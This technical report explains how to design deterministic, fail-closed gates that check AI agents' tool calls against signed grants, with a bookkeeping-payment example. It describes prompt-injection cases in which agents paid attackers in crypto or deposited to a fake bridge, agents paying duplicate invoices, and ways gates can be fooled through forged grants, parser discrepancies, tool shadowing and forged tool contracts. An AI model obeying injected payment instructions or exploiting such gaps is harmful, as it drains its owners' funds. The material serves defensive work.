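# Fail-closed reference monitors for AI agents' tool calls: design and soundness

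## Reference monitors and tool-using agents

A reference monitor is a system component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource and allows only those that an outside authority has permitted. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine. Developers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that can make payments, send emails or delete files. An agent's monitor is a gate between the model and its tools. The gate is a deterministic program, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. It compares each action the agent proposes with a grant (a signed record of what the agent may do) and returns allow or deny. A fail-closed gate also denies the action when it cannot finish a check.

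### How a tool call comes about

A language model can only produce output, so to let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model can then emit a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own; the developer's application extracts the arguments, runs the database query or the file write, and sends the result back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, in which the application sends the list of tools with its request and, once it has returned a call's output, the model produces either a final answer or more calls. One response can contain several calls, so a gate has to decide on each of them separately.

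After a tool call arrives and before its code runs, the action exists only as data. A gate works at this point, where a program can read the call and discard it before it has any effect. Developers can't gate some tools this way. Anthropic's own servers run web searches and sandboxed code, usually before the developer's application sees the response, so a gate inside that application comes too late to stop them.

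Ordinary tool-calling software already checks tool calls to some extent. OpenAI, for example, offers a strict mode that makes every call fit the tool's declared format, so that an amount is a number and a recipient is a string. This mode constrains only the form of a call, so it would still allow a transfer of 50,000 euros to a thief.

### Why the request needs checking

Agents read web pages, invoices, emails and tool outputs that their owners did not write. Prompt injection is text in this material that steers the agent as if it were an instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes examples that the security company Forcepoint found in web content, including a PayPal link with a fixed amount of $5,000 and full directions for completing the payment. Zscaler, another security company, found a site that posed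 as the home of a Python library and contained instructions for paying a "license fee" in cryptocurrency, placed off-screen where human visitors would not see them. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler gave 26 models a browser and a payment tool and sent them to the site. Four paid, all of which have since been superseded by newer models. The sums were small, and Zscaler's research director suspects that the attackers chose them to stay within agents' typical spending limits. If so, a cap on the amount does little against this attack, but allowing payments only to a fixed list of recipients stops it.

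In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) conclude that no amount of training can guarantee that a model will separate commands from data. They point out that the owner's instructions and the attacker's web page usually reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. The markers that separate system instructions from user text are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. Because nothing in the sequence proves where a sentence came from, the model has to infer the sentence's authority from its content, which the attacker can control. Their proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that some text will always get past a boundary that a model has learned from text. It supports the claim that training offers no guarantee, but it does not predict how often attacks succeed, and they mostly fail against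 good recent models.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small test of a gate for cryptocurrency wallets. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku, each worked through ten wallet tasks, six of which contained an injection. Opus resisted five of the six, but both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving funds between blockchains) that the attacker had planted in documentation. The experimenters had told the agents they were on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than in real use.

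Models also make mistakes without any injected command. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 current models buy data from simulated sellers in 80 payment tasks, with one run per model and task. When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine such requests it received and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine, while three other models completed all 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. (Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which operates the service through which the models ran.) The sellers prompted these errors with an ordinary lie of the kind that people also fall for. The second payment uses the right tool and goes to an approved seller at the agreed price, so only a record of the first payment reveals the error.

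### Anderson's reference monitor

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which he wrote with a panel of specialists for the US Air Force, addressed a similar problem. Defences at the time kept outsiders away from the computer but did nothing to stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a program to take over the operating system. Anderson concluded that the defence had to operate where programs execute and limit each program to the data and other programs that an external authority had approved for its user. An agent that has taken in a prompt injection is like that program, because it has legitimate access but may use it for an illegitimate purpose.

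The authorizations form a table, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program) and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the principle that the system checks every reference against such a table, and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that do the checking. "Reference monitor" now commonly refers to both. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

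A reference monitor must be tamperproof, because anyone who can alter it can make its decisions worthless. If an agent has a file-editing tool and write access to its own monitor's settings, the monitor effectively does not constrain it.

The system must also always invoke the reference monitor. Anderson reasoned that if some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements.

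Lastly, the monitor must be small enough that we can be sure its analysis and testing are complete. Otherwise, nobody has grounds to believe that it works in every case. Anderson thought little of the alternative, hiring people to break in, because this can reveal flaws but can't show that the system is secure.

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, as his own example shows. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. For input and output, though, the program relied on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would fill this gap, but the system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The same tradeoff applies to agent frameworks. Any code that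 can reach the payment service without passing the gate belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could break the guarantee, and every such addition makes that base harder to check.

Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions: positive identification of every user, protected communications, physical security and working hardware. A gate for agents inherits all of them.

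### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so the system refuses everything that no rule allows. They argue that this makes mistakes in the rules safer, because a wrongly refused request is quickly noticed. If someone leaves a supplier off a list of permitted recipients, the next payment to that supplier fails, somebody complains, and the list is corrected. If someone leaves a fraudster off a list of forbidden recipients, payments to the fraudster go through, and in normal use nobody notices. A fail-closed gate applies the same principle to failures in the machinery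 that enforces the rules. It denies a call when the database holding the list times out, for example, even if the list itself is correct.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They draw two consequences that matter for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For a gate, the principle means that every effect on the world must first pass through the gate.

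They presented the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and cautioned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can create false confidence in the whole system.

### What a gate is not

Three other safeguards often go by similar names, especially "guardrail". The most familiar is training a model to refuse. This changes what the model tends to propose, and it helps a lot. In the wallet experiment, the model did not follow most of the injections. But training cannot contain the facts that authorization depends on. Bhattarai and Vu observe that whether a certain agent may pay a certain supplier this morning is a property of the deployment, not of any text. A gate leaves the model unchanged and acts on the call. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed the same human-written attacks on payment agents with and without a gate, and counted 140 transfers to forbidden recipients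 in 76,842 runs without it and none in 69,297 runs with it.

A model judge is a second language model that reads the proposed call, and often the conversation around it, and decides whether the call looks acceptable. People confuse judges with gates because both act at the same point, but a judge applies a boundary it learned from examples. If it reads text written by an attacker, that text can sway its decision. Making a judge's answers repeatable does not fix this, because it may then make the same mistake every time. *Proof-Gated Signing* tested two model judges on a scripted version of the fake-bridge deposit, and both allowed it. The gate refused the deposit that the agents had proposed, as did a plain list of approved addresses. However, judges can weigh matters that no rule mentions, such as whether an invoice looks forged.

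A sandbox confines the effects of code that is already running, typically by limiting the files and network addresses it can reach. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), which specifies a signed "passport" for agents, compares a sandbox with a gate using the example of an agent that has a limit of $100 per transaction and attempts a $500 charge. The sandbox lets the charge through because it permits the payment service's address, whereas the gate denies it because it exceeds the limit. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the passport, but the logic holds regardless of who makes the comparison. Sandboxes also have an advantage over gates, because a gate can't control what a program does after allowing it to run, while a sandbox can still restrict it.

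### Hashes and signatures

A gate can safely accept a grant only if it can verify who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. Two cryptographic tools make this possible. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, so a gate can compare fingerprints instead of long documents.

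To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, which is kept secret, and a matching public key, which is shared. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the text of a document, and anyone with the public key can check it against the text. The check fails if the text has changed or if a different key produced the signature. An agent can therefore carry its own signed grant, but it cannot raise the limit written there without causing the check to fail. The signature does not prove that the signer had any right to authorize payments, or that the grant is still in force.

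### A bookkeeping agent

In this example, a company's bookkeeping agent pays supplier invoices through a tool called payments.transfer. The gate recognises grants signed by the issuer, which here is the company's accounts service. The accounts service signs a grant for a single payment to supplier S-104. This grant is much narrower than Uchibeke's sample passport, which covers three kinds of action and up to $25,000 of charges a day. A narrow grant limits the damage from an error, but every payment needs a new signature. The table compares the grant's terms with two calls that the agent might make.

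| Term of the grant | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: payments.transfer | payments.transfer | payments.transfer |
| Recipient: S-104 | S-104 | S-377 |
| Amount: at most 500 euros | 430 euros | 430 euros |
| Valid from 09:00 to 09:15 | arrives at 09:05 | arrives at 09:05 |
| Uses: one | none so far | none so far |
| Answer of the gate | allow | deny |

In call A the agent has read a genuine invoice. The gate checks the signature on the grant with the accounts service's public key and reads the time from its own clock. It compares the tool, the recipient and the amount with the grant's terms, and confirms that the grant hasn't been used before. All the checks pass, so the gate marks the grant as used and the payment software executes the transfer. If the agent sends the same call again at 09:06, the mistake that Chen and colleagues often saw, the gate denies the call because the grant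 has been used. The gate doesn't catch mistakes that stay within the terms. If the invoice had been for 340 euros and the model had swapped two digits, the gate would still have allowed a payment of 430.

Call B begins with a doctored invoice. A line in it gives S-377 as the supplier's new account, and the model accepts this as true. The resulting call is well formed, on time and under the limit. The gate never reads the invoice that misled the model. It compares S-377 with S-104, finds that they differ and returns deny, so the payment software receives nothing to execute.

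## Checking the issuer, the signature and the validity window

The comparison that stopped call B is useful only if the accounts service wrote "S-104" in the grant. An attacker who can give the agent a doctored invoice might also be able to give it a doctored or old grant. So before the gate checks any argument, it checks who issued the grant, whether anyone has changed it, and whether it is in force.

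### The fields of a grant

The terms in the bookkeeping example (tool, recipient, amount, time and number of uses) are the ones the company cares about. The gate needs more fields to check whether those terms can be trusted.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | payment grant, version 1 | Keeps other signed records from passing as grants |
| Identifier | G-7731 | Lets the gate look up withdrawals and earlier uses |
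| Issuer and key name | accounts service, key B | Points to a key on the gate's own list |
| Agent and session | bookkeeping agent, session 58 | Says who may use the grant |
| Tool and argument constraints | payments.transfer, S-104, at most 500 euros | Limits what the call may do |
| Validity window | 09:00 to 09:15 | Limits when |
| Uses | one | Limits how often |
| Delegation | at most two further steps | Says whether the agent may pass the grant on |
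| Signature | 64 bytes | Covers all the fields above |

Published designs differ most in how much a single grant covers. The passport in Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport lists everything an agent may do until further notice. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a policy engine decides, each time the agent proposes a call, whether to issue a token for that action, and a separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. The sample token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, allows one call and records the purpose that the agent declared. The model supplies that purpose, so it isn't evidence of good intentions, but recording it stops the agent from using the token for a different declared purpose.

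### The issuer

The gate keeps its own list of accepted issuers and their public keys, which an operator installs. It uses the key name in the grant only to find an entry on this list, and denies the call if there is none. This is called key pinning. If the gate instead took the public key from the grant, an attacker could create a new pair of keys, write a grant for 50,000 euros, sign it with the private key and enclose the public key, and the signature would verify. The verification procedure in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for certificates that tie agents to their tools, begins with the same check and returns deny unless the first issuer is in a fixed set of roots.

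The list should also fix the signing algorithm. Some formats, including the JSON Web Tokens that AgentCap uses, have a header that names the algorithm. If the gate uses whichever algorithm the header names, an attacker could label a forged grant as protected by a shared secret and use the issuer's public key as that secret. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) avoids the problem by supporting only Ed25519, a widely used public-key signature scheme, but every user would have to migrate if quantum computers became able to break it.

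A fixed list of issuer keys goes out of date when an issuer changes its key. In the *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), issuers publish their keys at a standard web address, and verifiers keep a copy that they refresh when a signature fails to verify. This avoids updating the list by hand, but anyone who takes over the web address can add a key, so the web server becomes part of the trusted computing base. For a gate that guards payments, it seems safer to have an operator install the new key before the issuer retires the old one.

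Each issuer's entry on the list should limit which tools its grants can cover. If the company's calendar service also signs grants, its entry should cover only calendar tools. Otherwise, an attacker who broke into that service could authorize payments.

### The signature

A valid signature from a listed key rules out changes only to the parts of the grant that it covers. If it didn't cover the expiry, an agent could extend an old grant by editing the date. If it didn't cover the agent's name, a thief could replace it with another. The signature therefore has to cover every field except itself.

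The signer signs a string of bytes, but the same grant can be written as many different strings. In JSON, the usual text format for such records, field order doesn't matter, spaces are optional, and 500 can also be written as 5e2. The issuer and the gate need a shared rule that turns each grant into exactly one string. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which one agent sends another a request with evidence and grants, and the receiver checks them much as a gate would. For this rule, the protocol uses a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and fixes how each number is written.

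A canonical encoding does not help if two programs read the original text differently. Suppose a grant contains the field "maximum amount" twice, once with 500 and once with 50,000. If the code that checks the signature keeps the first value and the code that checks the amount keeps the second, a valid signature authorizes the wrong limit. PCM rejects any text with a repeated field name. It also rejects numbers too large for the standard format, a rule Ghosh added after two separately written verifiers disagreed on 5 of 879 test messages. All five contained numbers like 1e400, which one parser treats as infinity and another rejects. It is safest for the gate to parse the grant once, strictly, and use the result for every check.

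Ghosh closes two further gaps. An issuer may use one key to sign several kinds of document, so PCM adds a tag for the kind of document before signing. A signature on a message therefore cannot pass as a signature on a grant. The verifier also rejects a few degenerate public keys, which many Ed25519 libraries do not check for. If one of these keys got onto the list, anyone could write down a single signature that would verify for every document.

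### Public-key signatures and shared secrets

Some systems protect their records with HMAC instead of a signature. HMAC computes a short code from the record and a secret key, and the verifier repeats the computation with the same key and compares the results. Anyone who can verify a code can therefore produce one. If the accounts service shared one secret with five gates, an intruder in any one of them could forge grants that the other four would accept. With Ed25519, the gates hold only public keys, so the intruder could make that gate allow anything but could not forge grants for the others.

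HMAC is reasonable when the same party issues and checks the record, as in *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026). Each user shares a secret key with the gateway, and every message from the user to the agent carries a code computed with that key from the user, the session, a hash of the text, a single-use random number and the time. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway could also produce a valid code. The operator can therefore use the records as evidence that a user sent a message, but an outsider who distrusts the operator can't rely on them, which could matter in a payment dispute. Kodathala chose HMAC partly for its speed, but that advantage is small in practice because AgentCap verifies its Ed25519 tokens in about 80 microseconds, while a model takes seconds to propose a call.

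### The validity window

The gate next checks that start ≤ now < expiry. It must do this each time the agent uses the grant, because a grant that was valid when the session began may have expired since. It must also take "now" from its own clock and never from the call, since an agent that could supply the time could make any expired grant pass this check.

The check is only as accurate as that clock. Suppose the gate's clock is 90 seconds slow. The example grant expires at 09:15:00, but the gate keeps accepting it until 09:16:30 true time. The gate also refuses genuine calls between 09:00:00 and 09:01:30 true time, because its clock hasn't reached the start of the window. A fast clock shifts the window the other way. An operator who knows that the error never exceeds 90 seconds can have the gate accept the grant only between 09:01:30 and 09:13:30 on its own clock. The gate then never accepts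 the grant outside the true window, but the usable window shrinks from fifteen minutes to twelve.

Short-lived grants need closely synchronized clocks. If AgentCap's policy engine and gateway ran on machines whose clocks differed by 90 seconds, a 30-second token would either last two minutes or arrive already expired, depending on which clock was ahead.

A stored decision can also stay valid after the grant behind it expires. APort's *Open Agent Passport v1.0*, an overview from Uchibeke's company, shows a signed decision that is valid for 300 seconds. If a gate reused an "allow" from 09:14 for that long, it would still permit payments at 09:18. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of this risk when they advised against remembering the results of checks. A gate that stores decisions should make each one expire no later than its grant.

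Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen grant, but not how much they can do with it in that time. In *AI Agent Passport Expiry Guide*, Uchibeke describes a support agent that issued three $500 refunds in an hour, and suggests that a 15-minute passport would have solved the problem. But the agent could easily have issued all three within 15 minutes, so it also needed a cap on the number or total value of refunds. The guide's sample code also renews a 15-minute passport whenever less than an hour remains, a condition that is always true. If the agent's own process runs this code, anyone who hijacks the agent can keep renewing the passport indefinitely.

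### Time as an input to the decision

The Open Agent Passport shows how a formal specification can omit an expiry check. Uchibeke writes that the system verifies signatures on every tool call and must deny the call if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended. But the printed algorithm has no signature or expiry step. It checks that the passport's status is "active" and that the passport includes the requested capability. It then finds the matching policy, checks how thoroughly the registry has verified the agent, and applies the policy's rules to the arguments.

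As written, the algorithm would accept a passport that expired yesterday if its status was still "active", and one whose spending limit somebody had raised after signing. Uchibeke's argument that the algorithm is fail-closed covers neither case, because it treats a passport as invalid only when its status is not active. The omission seems to be confined to the paper, since the company's guide says its service returns an error for requests on an expired passport. But Uchibeke invites other organizations to build their own implementations, and a team that worked from the algorithm alone would leave out both checks.

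The signature step is easy to add, because the same passport and key always give the same result. The expiry step conflicts with the paper's argument for determinism, which relies on the algorithm having no time-dependent branches. Uchibeke defines the decision as a deterministic function of the call, the passport and the policy. If the function reads the clock internally, it could allow call A at 09:05 and deny it at 09:20, although none of the three inputs has changed.

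Making the time a fourth input solves this:

authorize(call, passport, policy, now)

Comparing a given value of "now" with the start and expiry times always gives the same answer, so the function is deterministic again. The gate reads its clock once per decision, passes the reading to the function and writes it in the log. An auditor can later rerun the decision with the logged time and get the same answer. Using a single reading also prevents one step of a decision from using 09:14:59 and the next from using 09:15:00.

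Every other input that changes between calls needs the same treatment. Uchibeke's sample passport allows 60 calls a minute and has a daily spending cap. To check these limits, a gate needs the current time and a record of earlier calls. Whether the issuer has withdrawn the grant can also change between calls.

PCM makes decisions repeatable in a different way. The receiver compares the grant's expiry with the time stamped on the message, so an audit always reaches the original result. The agents hold no keys, so a trusted service called the signer stamps and signs each message for them. However, the receiver by default accepts messages up to 300 seconds old, so a request stamped at 09:14:59 could still succeed almost five minutes after the grant expired. A payment gate that needs a hard deadline should also check its own clock.

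### Withdrawing a grant early

Suppose the company learns at 09:04 that criminals have taken over S-104's bank account. The grant has a valid signature and runs until 09:15. To stop it sooner, the gate needs current information from outside the grant, such as a list of withdrawn identifiers. A status field inside the grant would not work, because a copy signed before the suspension will always contain "active". The designs differ widely in how long a bad grant can remain usable.

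| Design | Lifetime | Withdrawal before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport | Unlimited by default; otherwise up to ten years | The registry suspends the passport, with effect within 30 seconds |
| AgentCap | 30 seconds in the sample payment policy | The gateway checks for revocation at every use |
| PCM | At most 24 hours | None |
| aiAuthZ | 300 seconds to present a signed message, which then stays active for a limited time | The operator changes the policy on the gateway |

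Ghosh left out revocation and instead capped how long a grant lasts. Receivers can therefore check messages offline, but a mistaken grant may stay usable for a whole day. The only emergency measure is to remove the signer's key from the receivers' lists, which invalidates everything it has signed. If the key itself leaks, the cap doesn't help, because the thief can write any expiry into a new grant.

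AgentCap can also withdraw authority automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every denied call or other anomaly, so three in a row take it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. Below 0.3, the system revokes all the agent's tokens. This stops an agent that keeps probing for weaknesses, but it also penalizes honest mistakes heavily. The sample policy issues payment tokens only at a score of 0.8 or more, so a single denial suspends payments. Each normal outcome then closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 of them to get from 0.56 back to 0.8. An attacker who can provoke one denied call could stop a company's payments for some time.

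### Binding a grant to an agent, a session or a person

If a grant works for whoever presents it, anyone who copies it from a log file can use it. The issuer can prevent this by naming the agent and the session in the grant, as AgentCap does. The gate must then establish the caller's identity from evidence such as an authenticated connection, not from the caller's own claim. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), the service can require the agent to prove that it is the one named in the token.

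Ghosh points out that an identifier such as "uid:990101" is unique only within one signer, so two signers may give it to different agents. PCM therefore requires the same key to sign a message and every grant in it. Without this rule, an agent could use a grant that another signer had issued to a different agent with the same identifier.

These checks don't show that a human wanted the payment. In AgentCap, the policy engine issues tokens by rule, so a token shows that the policy permitted the call. PCM requires a named person to approve the exact terms of every original grant. The approver can't be the agent that receives the grant or someone approving their own agent's request, and each approval yields one grant. If the operator hasn't set up an approver, no grants can exist. This is much better evidence of consent, but a company that pays 200 invoices a day must either collect 200 approvals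 or have someone approve broad terms, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

aiAuthZ attaches authority to the human who is currently talking to the agent. The first verified message in a session ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Every tool call has to quote the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the policy for that user's role. There is no grant for the agent to carry, because the policy stays on a machine that the agent can't access. Suppose that a guest in a shared channel writes "the owner has approved this transfer". The gateway still treats the request as the guest's. A passport that describes only the agent can't make this distinction, Kodathala argues, so it must allow the tool for everyone or for no one. The method gives no protection when the owner asks the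 agent to read a document that contains an injection, because the resulting call runs with the owner's authority. Only limits on the arguments can stop it then.

### Passing a grant on

An agent often delegates part of its work to another agent, which then needs its own authority. Attenuation means that each grant in a chain of delegations allows no more than the one before it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent delegates the payment to a payments agent, which delegates it to a third agent that talks to the bank. The table shows two versions of the last grant.

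| | Original grant | First delegation | Second delegation, version 1 | Second delegation, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | accounts service | bookkeeping agent | payments agent | payments agent |
| Issued to | bookkeeping agent | payments agent | bank agent | bank agent |
| Recipient | S-104 | S-104 | S-104 | S-104 |
| Amount | at most 500 euros | at most 430 euros | at most 450 euros | at most 430 euros |
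| Expires | 09:15 | 09:10 | 09:08 | 09:08 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer of the gate | | | deny | allow |

The gate finds the accounts service's key on its list and verifies the original grant. The agents' keys are not on the list, so the gate takes each agent's public key from the preceding certificate in the chain, as in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. A gate must never take an issuer's key from an unverified grant, but this is safe because the gate has already verified the preceding certificate, starting from a pinned key. The gate then compares each grant with its predecessor. Version 1 fails because its 450-euro limit exceeds the payments agent's limit of 430. The original grant allowed 500, but the payments agent can't pass on more authority than it received. Version 2 narrows or keeps every term, and the bank agent can use it to pay the 430-euro invoice at 09:07.

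A delegation that left out the recipient condition would also fail, because it would allow any recipient. PCM's general rule is that for each condition in the old grant, the new grant must contain at least one condition that implies it. Any call that satisfies the new grant therefore satisfies the old one. The same holds for every delegation in the chain, so the call also satisfies the original grant.

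It can be hard to decide whether one condition implies another, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* leaves the question to each application. PCM uses a small table that covers equalities, lists of permitted values, and upper and lower bounds. The table is conservative, so PCM refuses some delegations that wouldn't widen the grant. For example, it refuses a delegation if the old grant says "exactly 81" and the new one says "at least 81 and at most 81", even though the two mean the same. In return, every verifier can apply the table in the same way. *AIP* allows richer rules in a logic language, but Prakash warns that a malicious token with deeply nested rules could use up the verifier's processor time. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a separate proposal from Uchibeke's, forbids widening in seven respects, including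 spending, time, reputation and values. Amounts and times have an obvious order, but it's less clear what would make one statement of values narrower than another.

AgentCap's rule is simpler. The action and the resource must stay the same, the number of calls allowed may not increase, and the expiry may not move later. The number of further delegations allowed must fall at every step, which also keeps chains finite. Unlike PCM, AgentCap's basic rule can't express the reduction from 500 to 430 euros, because it doesn't cover amounts. Version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport has no delegation.

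Revoking a grant must also disable every grant derived from it. If the accounts service revokes the original grant, the bank agent's grant must stop working too, even though nobody has revoked it directly. AgentCap therefore checks every link in the chain for revocation at each use. The printed procedure in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* checks only the last certificate, which is enough only if revoking a certificate automatically revokes all those below it.

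The gate has to count every use against the original grant, because comparing each grant with the one it came from does not detect an agent that delegates the same authority twice. The bookkeeping agent could delegate its single-use grant to two different agents. Each new single-use grant would be no wider than the original, but together they would allow two payments.

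## Checking the tool's identity and the arguments

After the gate accepts a grant for payments.transfer, it must check that the call will reach the tool the accounts service authorized and that the arguments meet the grant's terms. A matching name is weak evidence that the tool is the same, because a developer can ship new code under that name, an operator can change a setting, and the bank behind the tool can start treating the same request differently.

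### Closed registries

A closed registry is a fixed list of the tools an agent may call and the arguments each one accepts. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes the basic check. The gate looks up the tool's name, then denies the call if it lacks a required argument, includes an undeclared one, or has a value of the wrong type. The check also catches mistakes that models make on their own. Iyer gave ten older models prompts designed to provoke such mistakes and counted 322 faulty calls. The models invented a tool 34 times when they wrote their calls as plain JSON, but three times when the provider's software enforced the declared format.

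Iyer argues that this check must come before any other. A gate that decides by a tool's risk label finds no label for an invented tool, and software that runs every call the gate hasn't rejected will then run it. A fail-closed gate avoids this problem even without the check, because an invented name matches no grant. A registry cannot catch a call that names the wrong registered tool if the arguments fit that tool.

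Tool names become ambiguous when an agent gets its tools from several suppliers. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for listing and calling tools on external servers. If two servers both offer payments.transfer, an application that merges their lists may send the call to the wrong one. An attacker can cause this deliberately, which *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) calls tool-name shadowing. Iyer's remedy is to identify each tool by both its server and its name.

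Metere's design also checks the server itself. The server publishes a short signed document stating its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle, and the agent's software verifies the document against pinned keys. Separately, the operator lists which of the server's tools the agent may use. Metere's company connects its agent software, Enclawed, to Google's Gmail server with a list that includes searching mail and creating drafts. If an injection makes the agent request a tool that deletes everything, the software refuses before sending anything over the network. Google publishes no such signed document, so here the protection comes mostly from the operator's list.

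The signed document does not cover the code or argument formats of the server's tools, so an accepted server can still change what a tool does. Enclawed's open edition is also fail-open, because it only warns when a check fails.

### Tying a call to a tool version

Honest updates can change what a call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a repository-creation request that gives only a name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. If a model writes the call while version 1.4 is running, and the operator returns to version 1.3 before someone approves the call, the approved call creates a public repository even though its text is unchanged. In a similar case, two versions of a Microsoft Azure server differed on whether a new resource would accept connections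 from the public internet.

Comparing the tools' descriptions would not always reveal such a change. Two releases of a server for Git described a tool identically, but the older one treated an argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected it. In another test, an unchanged request for a task list went to a different session after a reconnection and returned a task from that session. Kim and Kang also built a tool whose default recipient changed while calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 waiting calls used the new default.

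The simplest defence is exact pinning. The grant includes a fingerprint of the tool's code, description and configuration, and the gate denies the call if the running tool doesn't match it. This causes little disruption for a grant that lasts 15 minutes, because the agent can request another one. But if calls wait days for human approval, every update to the tool invalidates the pending approvals.

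Formation-Consistent Dispatch, the method that Kim and Kang propose, is more flexible. When the model forms a call, the system records the exact version of the tool that the model saw, and at most one replacement version. The replacement qualifies only if

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

for the arguments in that particular call. A verifier predicts the effects from the replacement's source code, using a profile that a person has reviewed, and checks that they stay within what the call may do. Whether the prediction covers everything the code actually does depends on the profile. The system switches to the replacement only after the operator has fully retired the original version, and nobody can add another version to a call that already exists.

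Kim and Kang compared the methods on six calls that models had formed under version 1.4 of the GitHub server, which the operator then replaced with version 1.3. Three calls asked for a private repository and three left that setting out. Exact pinning blocked all six. Approving version 1.3 for every call completed all six and made three repositories public. Formation-Consistent Dispatch completed the three calls that asked for a private repository and blocked the other three.

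The profiles take work to write, but they can last for many releases. Four of them handled 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the other three needed a person to step in because the developers had reorganized the code. The GitHub profile covers a call only up to the request sent to GitHub, so it would miss a change inside GitHub's service. Exact pinning has the same limit, since a company can fingerprint its own payment software but not its bank's.

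### What signatures and descriptions leave open

A publisher's signature on a software release's manifest, the file that describes its contents, does not show that the code is harmless. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that correctly extracts text from scanned documents but also keeps documents from earlier calls. When it later sends an invoice to the text-recognition service it is allowed to use, it hides a salary sheet in the same request. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and network addresses a tool can reach, blocked a direct transfer to a forbidden address in every trial but never stopped this leak.

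Aun and colleagues defend against leaks by running each call in fresh copies of the tool and giving each copy only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs. The method limits what a tool can disclose, but doesn't prevent it from sending harmful commands to a permitted destination. For example, a malicious payment tool could still receive an approved call to pay S-104 and pay S-377 instead.

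Some gates also rely on what a tool's supplier declares about it. Risk-Aware Causal Gating, for example, reads what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. It then plans the most efficient route to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool on that route. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, tested what happens when an attacker forges these declarations. Relabelling a dangerous tool as low-risk worked in only a quarter of cases. A tool that sends email, for instance, is not on the route to summarizing a message, even if it is labelled low-risk. Forging both what the tool needs and what it produces worked every time, because the tool then appeared to reach the goal in one step.

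Their defence, ContractGuard, accepts only declarations with a trusted signature and compares them with a trusted reference copy. It also discards any effect that the tool did not declare. Iyer and Suresh Babu searched 256 combinations of forgeries for each of eight dangerous tools and found none that defeated all three measures, though some defeated the first two. This result assumes that the reference copy is genuine and comes from a simulation in which ContractGuard can discard an effect after the tool has produced it, which is not possible with a bank transfer.

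The bookkeeping gate doesn't plan routes, but it also depends on an accurate description of the tool. The accounts service signed the grant on the basis that payments.transfer makes one transfer to the named recipient. If the tool also sets up a monthly standing order, the gate cannot detect this.

### Conditions on the arguments

Written out in full, the argument constraints for the example payment are:

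- recipient = "S-104"
- currency = "EUR"
- 0 < amount ≤ 500
- no other arguments

A grant that covered several suppliers would use set membership instead of equality, such as recipient ∈ {S-104, S-118}.

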